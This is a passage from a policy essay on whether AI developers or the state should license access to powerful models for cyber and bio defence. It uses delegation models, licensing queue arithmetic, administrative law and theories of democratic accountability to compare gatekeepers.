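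The average loss is 1/48 + b², or 0.061 for a bias of 0.2, compared with 0.040 from letting the developer decide. When the bias is small, the developer can credibly give more than two reports, but the loss always stays above b². At a bias of 0.25 or more, the developer would always report "high" and the state would ignore it.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a principal should delegate a decision rather than ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A state that makes the decision itself but relies entirely on what the company tells it can do worse than one that lets the company decide.

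An intermediary helps somewhat. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that a neutral mediator can get more information out of the informed party by adding noise to the messages. The best mediator reduces the loss to b(1 − b)/3, or 0.053 in the example, which still exceeds the 0.040 loss from delegation. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* comes closer to overturning Dessein's conclusion. A minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias, and for some degrees of disagreement this arrangement does better than delegation. A security agency that leans towards caution could play a similar role between a developer and the official who decides.

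All this concerns claims that officials can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with verifiable information, which a company can withhold but not falsify. Test results that a public body can reproduce are verifiable in this sense, but an investigator's impression that an odd-looking account is harmless usually isn't.

### Discretion up to a public limit

The state can also let the developer decide but set a fixed cap on openness. In the model, the best cap is 1 − b, or 0.8 when the bias is 0.2. The developer then chooses its preferred level when θ is below 0.6 and stops at 0.8 when θ is higher.

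The cap is set there because the state can infer from a developer at the cap that θ lies between 0.6 and 1, and the best single level for that range is its midpoint, 0.8. Ball and Gao (2023) give the general form of this condition in *Benefiting from Bias*, and it implies that a more biased agent should get less discretion.

The loss has two parts. For values of θ below 1 − 2b, the developer overshoots by b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). Above that point, the error moves evenly from b too open to b too strict, which contributes (2/3)b³. The sum is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.029 for a bias of 0.2. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other rule does better when the state has no information of its own, even if the state can choose at random. Once the bias reaches one half, the best rule leaves the developer no discretion.

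Such a cap might let a developer decide for itself which security teams get access for malware analysis, while requiring background checks before it offers exploit development. The developer could still use its information in ordinary cases, but would lose discretion where its bias would do the most harm.

The state also has to accept the developer's choices below the cap. When a developer with a known bias of 0.2 chooses 0.7, officials can work out that the right level is 0.5, and they will be tempted to impose it. If they do, the developer will start asking for more than it wants, and its decisions will become as uninformative as unverifiable advice. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off for a similar reason, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. His result doesn't cover a state that has its own information, such as intelligence about an applicant,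 and so has better grounds for a veto. Officials may keep their word without a legal commitment if they expect to deal with developers for years. In *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), a repeated relationship sustains a cap when biases are small.

### A state that runs its own tests

Now suppose the state runs its own tests on the AI model and learns whether θ lies in the lower or upper half of the range. This halves the standard deviation of its uncertainty. The state then sets the level at the middle of the correct half and loses 1/48, or about 0.021, without relying on the developer.

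The public now loses just over 0.008 less when the state decides than when the capped developer does, provided that the state's testing and procedures take no time. If delay adds more than that to the public's loss, the developer should decide. The margin is about a tenth of what the public loses when the state decides in complete ignorance, so even a moderately slow agency could erase it. If the developer's bias is below about 0.16, the public does better with the capped developer even when the state decides instantly.

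Testing can be useful even if the state never takes over the decision, because the state can use the results to set a better cap. With a bias of 0.2, the cap would be 0.3 when θ is in the lower half of its range and 0.8 when it is in the upper half. The loss falls to 0.019, slightly less than when the state decides alone.

| Who decides | Average public loss | With a bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| State with no information | 1/12 | 0.083 |
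| State after unverifiable advice, two messages | 1/48 + b² | 0.061 |
| State after the best mediated advice | b(1 − b)/3 | 0.053 |
| Developer with full discretion | b² | 0.040 |
| Developer under a cap of 1 − b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.029 |
| State whose tests halve its uncertainty | 1/48, plus the cost of delay | 0.021, plus the cost of delay |
| Developer under a cap based on those tests | b² − (8/3)b³, plus any cost of delay | 0.019, plus any cost of delay |

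These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has put real access policies on a scale from 0 to 1 or estimated any developer's bias, and 0.2 is a convenient value. The model is useful for showing which facts would change the answer.

### Which way developers lean

Bias arises because a company's gains and losses differ from the public's. Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, became public in October 2026 and gives some evidence about the company's incentives. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising because a prospectus exists to warn shareholders, but a company that answers to shareholders will also tend to give harms to them more weight than harms to others.

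The need for revenue pushes developers to widen access. Before Anthropic filed its S-1, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Anthropic reportedly hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, about 31 times its annualised revenue in July. Investors paying that price would be counting on substantial growth. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and has $131 billion on hand.

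Competition also pushes developers toward granting more access. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a warning that Anthropic will lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and as a refusal to slow development unless the whole industry does. A strict developer also protects the public less when a competitor is lax, because malicious users can go to the competitor. If one developer has a bias of 0.1 and another a bias of 0.3, these users can choose the second, whose policy is more open. A cap that binds both developers closes this gap, but a promise by only one of them does not.

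Revenue can also distort the choice between applicants. Business customers are especially important to Anthropic, and in April 2026 it overtook OpenAI in how many it had, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). One executive quoted there called the risk of such customers switching to cheaper models "existential". A company in that position has a reason to approve a large bank before a four-person hospital team, and to hesitate before cutting the bank off. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview included large firms, but many of them maintain widely used software, so a public gatekeeper might have chosen them too.

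A cap on overall openness doesn't correct this kind of favouritism. Labour economists have studied similar problems in hiring. Martellini and Menzio (2023) study how best to regulate a firm that is biased against one group of applicants, when only the firm can see how well each applicant fits the job. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel 2019) considers a manager who combines test results with impressions from interviews. Under some conditions, the employer can let the manager hire anyone as long as the average test score is high enough. A regulator could adapt this by scoring applicants on facts it can check, such as their account security and the services that depend on them. The developer would still choose individual applicants but could not fill its programme with customers who spend heavily but score poorly.

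Fear of scandal and liability pushes developers towards strictness. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of damage to its chief executive's reputation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length alone is weak evidence of that fear, since lawyers list risks partly to protect a company from its shareholders. But a developer would make headlines if a disaster were traced to an access licence it granted, and would probably go unmentioned if a hospital suffered a break-in because it couldn't get one.

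The high refusal rates that defenders met in 2026 are consistent with this fear, but also with a developer that doesn't know where to draw the line. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic understated to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the filing makes the company look more commercial than it is.

The evidence shows motives on both sides but not which is stronger, and that probably depends on the decision and its timing. A rival's release strengthens the motive to loosen restrictions on a model, while a recent attack strengthens the motive to turn away an unfamiliar applicant.

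### If the state misjudges the bias

The best cap depends on the developer's bias, b, which the state has to estimate. If the state assumes a bias of 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8, but the true bias is 0.4, the public loses 0.088. That is slightly more than if the state had ignored the developer and chosen 0.5. With the correct cap of 0.6, the loss would have been 0.075. Overestimating the bias does much less harm. If the developer has no bias, the loss from a cap of 0.8 is only 0.003.

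If the state is wrong about the direction of the developer's bias, the cap does nothing. A developer that is too cautious by 0.2 never reaches it, and the public loses the full 0.040. A floor of 0.2, the minimum level of access that the developer must offer, brings the loss back down to 0.029. The state can impose both limits without knowing which way the developer leans, because a bias of 0.2 in either direction will trigger only one of them. Access policy usually focuses on ceilings, but a duty to serve qualified defenders would be just as useful against a company that fears scandal.

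Developers may also differ in their biases. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, found that a principal in this position should set the same cap for every agent, rather than offer them different terms, if the principal's losses rise steeply enough as errors grow. This favours a common rule over separate bargains with each company.

The state may not even know which levels of openness are likely to be right. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, looked for the rule that performs best in the worst case. When the agent wants higher levels than the principal, that rule lets the agent choose freely where disagreement is small and treats all very high reports alike. Between these ranges it uses lotteries, which a licensing authority would find hard to defend to a hospital it had refused. They also found that when one agent makes several decisions and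 the principal doesn't know how they are related, the principal gains nothing by linking them, provided the preferences are similar in structure. Threshold, admission and supervision decisions may not meet that condition, but the result gives some support for delegating each separately.

### If the developer does not know the answer

The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows θ exactly. This is unrealistic for threshold decisions, where neither side can say how much harm a capability would add. If the developer's uncertainty is half the state's, the loss from full delegation rises by 1/48, and delegation beats an uninformed state only when the bias is below 0.25, rather than 0.289.

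Developers also have to spend money to gather information. Ball and Gao note that an agent with little control over a decision has little to gain from studying it, so a tight cap could lead a company to employ fewer investigators. They also find that a principal sometimes prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one because the biased agent is easier to motivate. But discretion doesn't guarantee useful research. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who has the power to decide learns what is best for himself and does that. A developer with full discretion might put more effort into learning which customers will pay for access than which hospitals need it.

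### If the state has a bias of its own

The state's loss is 0.021 only if officials want what is best for the public. If they aim for a level that is wrong by s, the loss rises by s². The state's advantage over a capped developer disappears once s exceeds about 0.09, less than half the developer's bias in the example. A state that knows less than the developer therefore has to be considerably less biased to do better.

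Officials can be partisan about the companies they regulate. During the dispute over US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted that his department had thrown the company out "forever" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune, 2026). His hostility makes it unsafe to assume a bias of zero, though it does not prove that the controls were unjustified or that he was behind them. People who agree on all the facts may also disagree about which level is best for the public, and in that case s has no agreed value.

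### If too much access is worse than too little

The squared loss treats errors in both directions alike. If access that is too open does four times as much harm as access that is too strict by the same amount, a state with no information should choose 1/3 instead of 1/2, which gives a loss of 0.148. Giving full discretion to a developer with a bias of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.160, so the uninformed state now does better.

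| Cost of too open relative to too strict | State with no information | Developer with full discretion | Developer under the best cap | State after testing, before delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap 0.80) | 0.021 |
| Four times | 0.148 | 0.160 | 0.096 (cap 0.60) | 0.037 |
| Ten times | 0.192 | 0.400 | 0.178 (cap 0.37) | 0.048 |

The loss from delay that a testing state can tolerate also rises, from 0.008 to about 0.059 in the second row. This supports a larger public role in biology, where one wrongly admitted user might cause an epidemic. The case is less clear in computer security, because refusing defenders also leaves systems open to attack. If excessive strictness were the worse error, the same developer would still lose only 0.040 with full discretion, while the ignorant state would lose 0.148.

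Unequal exposure to harm matters for single applicants too. Suppose that 30% of a certain type of applicant are trustworthy, and that admitting an untrustworthy one does four times as much harm as admitting a trustworthy one does good. The public would then want to admit only applicants who are at least 80% likely to be trustworthy. A developer that bears less of the harm might set its bar at 40%. With no further information, both would refuse all applicants of this type. Now suppose the developer runs a check that exposes half of them as frauds, so that 60% of the rest are trustworthy. The developer admits the rest, although the expected harm is well above the expected benefit. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves the general result that delegation can become worse for the principal when a misaligned agent learns more.

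### If the harm is permanent

The model also omits time. Suppose a policy lasts ten months and everyone discovers the right level after the first month. If the gatekeeper was too strict, it can relax the policy, so the public bears one month's loss. If it was too open and a user has obtained a working method for making a toxin, withdrawing the licence doesn't take the method back, and the loss continues for all ten months. Errors towards openness then cause ten times as much loss as errors towards strictness, as in the last row of the table, and full discretion is the worst arrangement by a wide margin.

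When harm can be permanent, the risk from delay also depends on whether the user has access while the gatekeeper decides. An applicant waiting for admission has no access, so a slow decision mostly risks losses from strictness. Many of these end when the licence arrives, though a hospital attacked while it waits can't undo the attack. A suspect user under supervision usually still has access, so delay gives that user more time to do irreversible damage.

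## How fast each gatekeeper can act and how many cases it can handle

A gatekeeper has to cut off dangerous users before they do more damage, answer ordinary applicants while they still need the tool, and change its rules as models improve. It can be fast at one of these tasks and slow at another. US agencies can suspend access or issue a rule quickly when the law lets them skip the usual steps, but they are much slower at deciding routine applications.

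### Emergency suspension

A developer can suspend a user by changing a setting on its own servers. When a customer changes which of its staff or projects may use reduced safeguards, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says to allow 10 to 15 minutes for the change to take effect. OpenAI can presumably cut off a customer about as quickly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how long it takes to suspend a user after a serious alert. Some misuse campaigns ran for weeks before Anthropic stopped them, so noticing misuse probably takes far longer than ending it.

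Governments can act quickly too. In mid-June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, then relaxed them about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). But officials need someone to tell them about the danger, and they rely on the developer to carry out such an order. When a licence holder turns malicious, the first sign will usually be an alert at the developer, and a theft that takes two or three hours could be over before an agency gave permission to act. The developer therefore needs the power to suspend a user immediately, even if the state grants the licences.

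### Waiting for a licence

Developers publish target times for admission decisions, but not measured times. In July 2026 Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. In early October, when organisations could first apply for Mythos, its target was seven business days. The target has since returned to two days for Defense Access, but high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

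OpenAI gives no target time for deciding on applications from organisations. The applicant fills in a form, an outside company verifies the business, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. Individuals may get a quicker answer, because the programme started in February with automated identity verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

The closest public comparison is export licensing. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether a named customer may receive technology with both civilian and military uses. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The bureau has nine days for a first look, and other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to interagency committees, and the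 whole process should take no more than 90 days.

That average covers only the applications that the bureau finished. Exporters report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. In that survey, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, also surveyed 31 firms and found that 31% had licences pending for one to two years. Both surveys went through business groups that want faster licensing, and firms with complaints were more likely to answer. The results are therefore better evidence about difficult cases, especially sales of chip technology to China, than about the typical application.

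Critics blame the bureau's current leaders. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) points out that the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff and that the average review took only 38 days in 2023. But the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the 2024 average at 60 days, which would mean that most of the slowdown came before those losses. (The bureau's present leaders have an interest in that figure, since it makes their predecessors look slow.)

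The number of applications doesn't explain the slowdown either. The bureau handled 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, about a quarter more than in 2025. Several exporters told CSIS that their China applications were stuck at the final stage while staff waited for policy guidance from the bureau's leaders. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten that wait.

In fiscal 2023 the bureau approved 85% of applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, and denied 2%, according to Maritime Professional. Delay therefore mainly harms applicants who would have got their licence anyway.

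Newer models would also arrive during waits this long. An organisation that applied for Mythos 5.1 on 6 October and waited 62 days would get its answer on 7 December, after Anthropic had already added Mythos 5.2 to the programme. A state gatekeeper would have to license organisations for a type of capability, as Anthropic does with its tiers, because a licence for one model could be out of date by the time it was granted.

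### A queue with 15 reviewers

Suppose a gatekeeper receives 200 applications every working day and has 15 reviewers who each clear ten a day. They clear 150 in total, so the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,000 after 20 working days. A new applicant then waits almost seven working days while the reviewers clear the earlier cases. If both rates hold, after a year of 250 working days the backlog is 12,500 and the wait is about four months.

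Five more reviewers would keep the backlog at its current size, and ten more would clear it in 20 working days. The gatekeeper can also change how it handles applications.

Automatic checks can compare an applicant's details with company registers and lists of banned accounts. If they settle 30% of new applications, 140 a day reach the reviewers, so the backlog shrinks by ten a day. Public agencies can use such tools too. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says AI is cutting months off its licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

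Risk tiers move reviewers' time from easy cases to difficult ones. Suppose 160 of the 200 daily applications are routine and a reviewer can clear 20 of those a day. Eight reviewers can keep up with them. The other seven can handle the remaining 40 at six a day each, which gives every difficult case more attention than before. The backlog stops growing but shrinks by at most two cases a day.

Licensing whole organisations reduces the number of applications. If 120 of the day's 200 applicants work for organisations that send four people each, 30 organisations can apply in their place, leaving 80 individual applicants. Even if each organisation takes twice as long to review as an individual, the day's work falls from 200 ordinary cases to the equivalent of 140.

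| Change made when the backlog is 1,000 | Daily change in backlog | Backlog after 20 more working days | Wait for a new applicant at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +50 | 2,000 | 13.3 working days |
| Five more reviewers | 0 | 1,000 | 5 working days |
| Risk tiers | −2 | 960 | 5 working days if routine, 3.8 if difficult |
| Automatic checks | −10 | 800 | 5.3 working days, or none if settled automatically |
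| Licences for organisations | −10 | 800 | 5.3 working days |
| Automatic checks and licences for organisations | −52 | 0 | None |

*Illustrative figures. An organisation's application counts as two cases.*

Applicants can get past the automatic checks by learning what they look for, or by describing risky work as routine. When a whole organisation holds a licence, the gatekeeper no longer vets each user, so one wrong approval for Red Team Access could admit 75 people.

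Ten cases per reviewer per day is also a generous assumption, since it allows 48 minutes for each. In 2023 the export bureau cleared roughly 150 applications per working day, the same as this hypothetical team of 15. The division responsible had 218 posts in 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, and three other departments helped with the reviews. The division's staff also write regulations and classify goods, so the comparison overstates the difference in staffing. But a state that vetted AI users as carefully as foreign buyers of chips would still need far more than 15 people for 200 applications a day.

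The bureau already uses some of these shortcuts. During a government shutdown it prioritised exports urgently needed for national security or the safety of life and property, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A similar rule could move a hospital under attack to the front of the queue. The bureau also lets some approved organisations receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In September 2025 it revoked such authorisations for foreign-owned chip factories in China, which now need separate licences. Withdrawing a licence that covers a whole organisation can therefore give the state more applications to review.

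### Changing the rules

Developers can rewrite their rules within weeks. When the three-tier programme opened in October, companies that wanted to build security products on the model could not apply, but Anthropic now accepts applications for some defensive products.

US agencies can also act quickly. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The rule took effect immediately, and the bureau suspended it about six weeks later. Export law allowed both steps without prior public comment, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolongs the suspension to January 2027. Companies have therefore spent more than a year not knowing whether the rule will return.

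The bureau's main AI rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, lasted an even shorter time. The rule, published in January 2025, restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some highly capable systems. In May, under a new president, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Outsiders cannot tell whether agencies met the 60-day deadline in Executive Order 14409, because the framework is still unpublished.

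The European Union took longer but produced a more stable result. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The duties for such models began in August 2025. Independent experts took more than nine months to write a code of practice explaining how to meet those duties, and it came out about two months late. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Parliament and the member states' governments get at least three months to object.

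A law that contains a technical threshold can easily be out of date by the time it takes effect. Legislators can avoid this by deciding who sets the threshold and letting an agency revise the number. Each revision still takes months, so developers will usually have to make the first threshold decision about a new model.

### What speed costs

Fast decisions produce more mistakes, and automated ones repeat the same mistake for every similar applicant. Anthropic said in July that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users. It apologised, but those users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

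Applicants who are refused may have no one to appeal to. OpenAI's support staff, for example, cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says that Anthropic approved him instantly, but OpenAI refused him after he passed its identity check, and its support staff told him they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't give.

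Errors may grow with volume, judging by the figures for ordinary accounts. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000, or about 11%, up from 3% in the previous six months. Bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously.

Full hearings for everyone would be impractical at this scale. If each of the 398,000 appeals took an hour, about 400 people would have to work full time to hear them. There are far fewer holders of access licences, and they depend more on their access, so a hearing for each is realistic.

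### Acting first and holding the hearing afterwards

In emergencies, US law generally lets an agency act first if it offers a hearing soon afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to give written notice and a chance to comply before they withdraw a licence, except when the violation is wilful or when public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

The Supreme Court has accepted this approach for more than a century. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it allowed the city to seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. But the hearing has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a state had suspended a racehorse trainer's licence for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but ruled against the state because its law did not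 guarantee a prompt hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed up to 90 days between a suspended bank president's request for a hearing and the decision.

Ninety days would be far too long for a hospital that loses its access during an attack, so a law on access licences would need to guarantee a hearing within days. Export controls are a poor basis for such a law, because the statute behind them exempts the bureau from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on licences. The government can therefore act quickly without giving the user the hearing that the Act would normally require, though the user can still bring a constitutional claim.

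In an emergency, the developer would cut off the user and notify a public body, which would then hear both sides and could order the developer to restore access. This review would give the user an independent decision without giving an attacker more time. The arrangement largely answers the objection that states are too slow to handle emergency suspensions, provided that the developer can act on its own alerts.

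A hospital waiting for its first licence could receive provisional access. Anthropic already gives applicants for a higher tier the lower one while it reviews the rest of their case. A state could do the same, but it would also need a deadline with consequences for missing it. The export bureau has a 90-day limit, yet two-thirds of the firms that Zheng surveyed had licences pending for at least three months. If the agency missed its deadline, a verified, low-risk applicant could automatically receive the lowest tier, so the hospital would have some help while it waited. The higher tiers would need a different remedy, such as a court order requiring the agency to decide, because automatic approval could admit an attacker.

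## What public accountability adds to expertise

A hospital that is refused access to an AI capability can still ask why the gatekeeper should be the one to decide, even if the gatekeeper knows more than anyone else and acts quickly. Much of the case for letting companies license access depends on what developers know, so it matters whether knowledge gives anyone a right to decide for others.

### Being right without being in charge

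In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that being right does not make an expert anyone's boss. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking and still have no right to confiscate the cigarettes. Estlund called inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies his argument to the extreme case of a superintelligent AI with the power to govern.

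Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what a government should do. But he thinks reasonable people can disagree about who knows more, and that power over everyone needs a justification all reasonable people could accept. On this view, the hospital could accept proof that Anthropic's investigators are excellent and still ask who gave Anthropic the authority to decide.

Supporters of company licensing can argue that Anthropic isn't governing anyone, because it owns the model and may choose its customers, as a locksmith may decline to teach a stranger. This argument is good for most products, but it is weaker when defenders need a capability that only a few companies offer, because a refusal then affects whether a hospital can protect itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit, as Rost explains, considers people unfree if someone has the unchecked capacity to interfere with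 them, even if that person never uses it. A company that can withdraw an essential defensive tool at its sole discretion comes close to having that capacity, however well it behaves.

Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to experts. He held that authority is justified when people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than if they followed their own judgement. The hospital already has reasons to protect its patients and to avoid damaging anyone else's network. If obeying the developer's limits on exploit tools serves those aims better than the hospital's own guesses, the developer has a claim to be obeyed, even without a vote. An ignorant agency would have no such claim. Raz accepted this consequence, remarking in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. A developer's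 safety staff might claim the same exemption on the safety of models.

But Raz's argument depends on people being able to judge the authority's record, as Rost points out. The hospital can't judge Anthropic's or OpenAI's record, because the figures they publish on bans and appeals cover ordinary accounts and do not show how often they refuse a qualified defender or admit a fraud. Anyone defending company licensing on Raz's grounds therefore has to ask the companies to disclose more.

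The pharmacologist's exemption also covers only her own choices. She may know better than the government which pills to take, but that does not entitle her to decide which ones to sell to her neighbours. Licensing access to an AI model involves deciding between people with conflicting interests, and a developer cannot settle that conflict just by knowing the model well. The hospital wants the tool, while a household across town has reason to fear what a wrongly admitted user would do with it.

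### What the facts leave open

Suppose everyone agrees that admitting 500 more small organisations to Red Team Access would prevent 20 serious break-ins a year, but that one of the organisations would be an impostor and would cause a large power cut once every ten years on average. Over ten years, the choice is between preventing 200 break-ins and preventing one power cut.

Someone who thinks the power cut is as bad as 100 break-ins would admit the organisations, while someone who thinks it is as bad as 300 would refuse them. More testing would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about what will happen. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. The patients of small hospitals gain, while the power cut hits a whole city, including people who will never use those hospitals.

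The judgement about how to weigh excessive openness against strictness can matter more than the technical details. In the decision model, the best cap fell from 0.80 to 0.37 when excessive openness was given ten times the weight of strictness instead of equal weight. A developer that chooses this weight is settling a political question, even if its staff consider the choice part of their risk assessment.

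Officials have no special insight into the right weight either, but public accountability lets people find out which weight the officials used, argue against it and replace the officials who chose it. This matters most for threshold decisions and general admission rules. It matters less for questions of fact, such as whether an applicant runs a hospital, where the applicant needs a way to get mistakes corrected.

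Elections are an imprecise way to hold officials accountable for licensing decisions, since very few voters choose a president for his views on technical subjects such as malware analysis. Democracies already leave many technical decisions to unelected central banks and regulators. According to Rost, these bodies are accountable through legislative oversight, judicial review and public transparency. A licensing agency would be accountable in the same indirect way, so its procedures would matter a great deal.

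### Six requirements for a gatekeeper

The political scientist Mark Bovens, whom Rost follows, divides accountability into three parts. Outsiders can see what an institution does, it has to justify its decisions to them, and it faces consequences if it performs badly. Applied to access licences, this gives six requirements:

- The gatekeeper publishes its criteria, so that applicants can prepare and outsiders can object to the criteria themselves.
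- It gives reasons for a refusal that are specific enough for the applicant to correct an error or fix a weakness.
- It treats similar applicants alike, so that a small team with sound security does not lose out to a bank that spends more.
- A refused applicant can appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.
- An independent body, such as a court, can examine a decision and overturn it.
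- The people affected can remove the officials responsible, directly or through representatives they elect.

The requirements support each other. Without published criteria, an applicant can't tell whether a rival received better treatment, and a court has nothing to measure the decision against. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A secret rule doesn't meet that standard, even if officials apply it fairly.

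Giving reasons is the hardest requirement to meet in full, because some refusals will rest on intelligence that the government can't reveal. British courts partly address this problem by letting a security-cleared lawyer see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person, though the lawyer generally can't discuss the evidence with that person. A licensing law could offer similar representation to an applicant that an intelligence service suspects of being a front.

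### How the company programmes measure up

Anthropic and OpenAI do best on published criteria. Both state who may apply to each tier and what they check, and Anthropic also lists grounds for refusal. Some of these grounds, such as an applicant's line of work or legal environment, are so broad that they could justify refusing almost anyone outside a few familiar industries and countries.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It also notes security researchers' complaints that they don't understand what kind of access they have received. Anthropic's October terms, published after the analysis, address criteria better than recourse. Applicants refused by Anthropic can only ask it again, which is a weak form of appeal, and OpenAI's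 support staff cannot reverse a refusal.

Equal treatment is difficult to judge from outside. Glasswing partners kept their access without a new approval, whereas newcomers to Anthropic's top tier go through an in-depth review. The partners had already shown how they would use the model, which is a fair reason to treat them differently, but they had the chance to show this only because Anthropic had invited them.

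Neither company lets refused applicants appeal to an outside body that can reverse its decision. Each company's owners and directors can dismiss the people who run its programme, but the hospital and the household can't.

### The federal role since July 2026

The US government became involved in admission decisions without publishing any rules for them. On 17 July, CNBC reported that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. The report, summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relied on two people familiar with the matter. One of them said the White House would approve companies through Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities it had launched that week.

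The Next Web also reports that an official responded by denying that the government approves model releases and calling the companies' participation voluntary. That does not contradict the report, because approving a model's release is different from approving its users. Anthropic later confirmed in its October terms that the government has a role in reviewing applications to the top tier. The terms do not mention such a role for the two lower tiers, so the claim that the White House now decides who gets access is too broad.

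The voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for was due on 1 August, and on 3 August the White House said it was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that an official said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

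The next day, representatives of more than ten AI companies went to the White House to go through the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that officials confirmed they would give the details only to the companies at the meeting. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may not have been quite as finished as the White House said.

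Outsiders know the framework's contents from people briefed on the meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects their accounts. They describe a covered model as a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk, though the framework apparently defines neither part clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees would face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

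None of these accounts explains how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, so a hospital that wanted to apply would not know whom to ask or what to prove. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, and that companies outside the programme are left guessing about it. The White House has not named the partners or said whether they include foreign governments.

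The framework also has no single department or official in charge, 高 reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lead the work together, so each can blame the other two when something goes wrong.

### The attempt to see the rules

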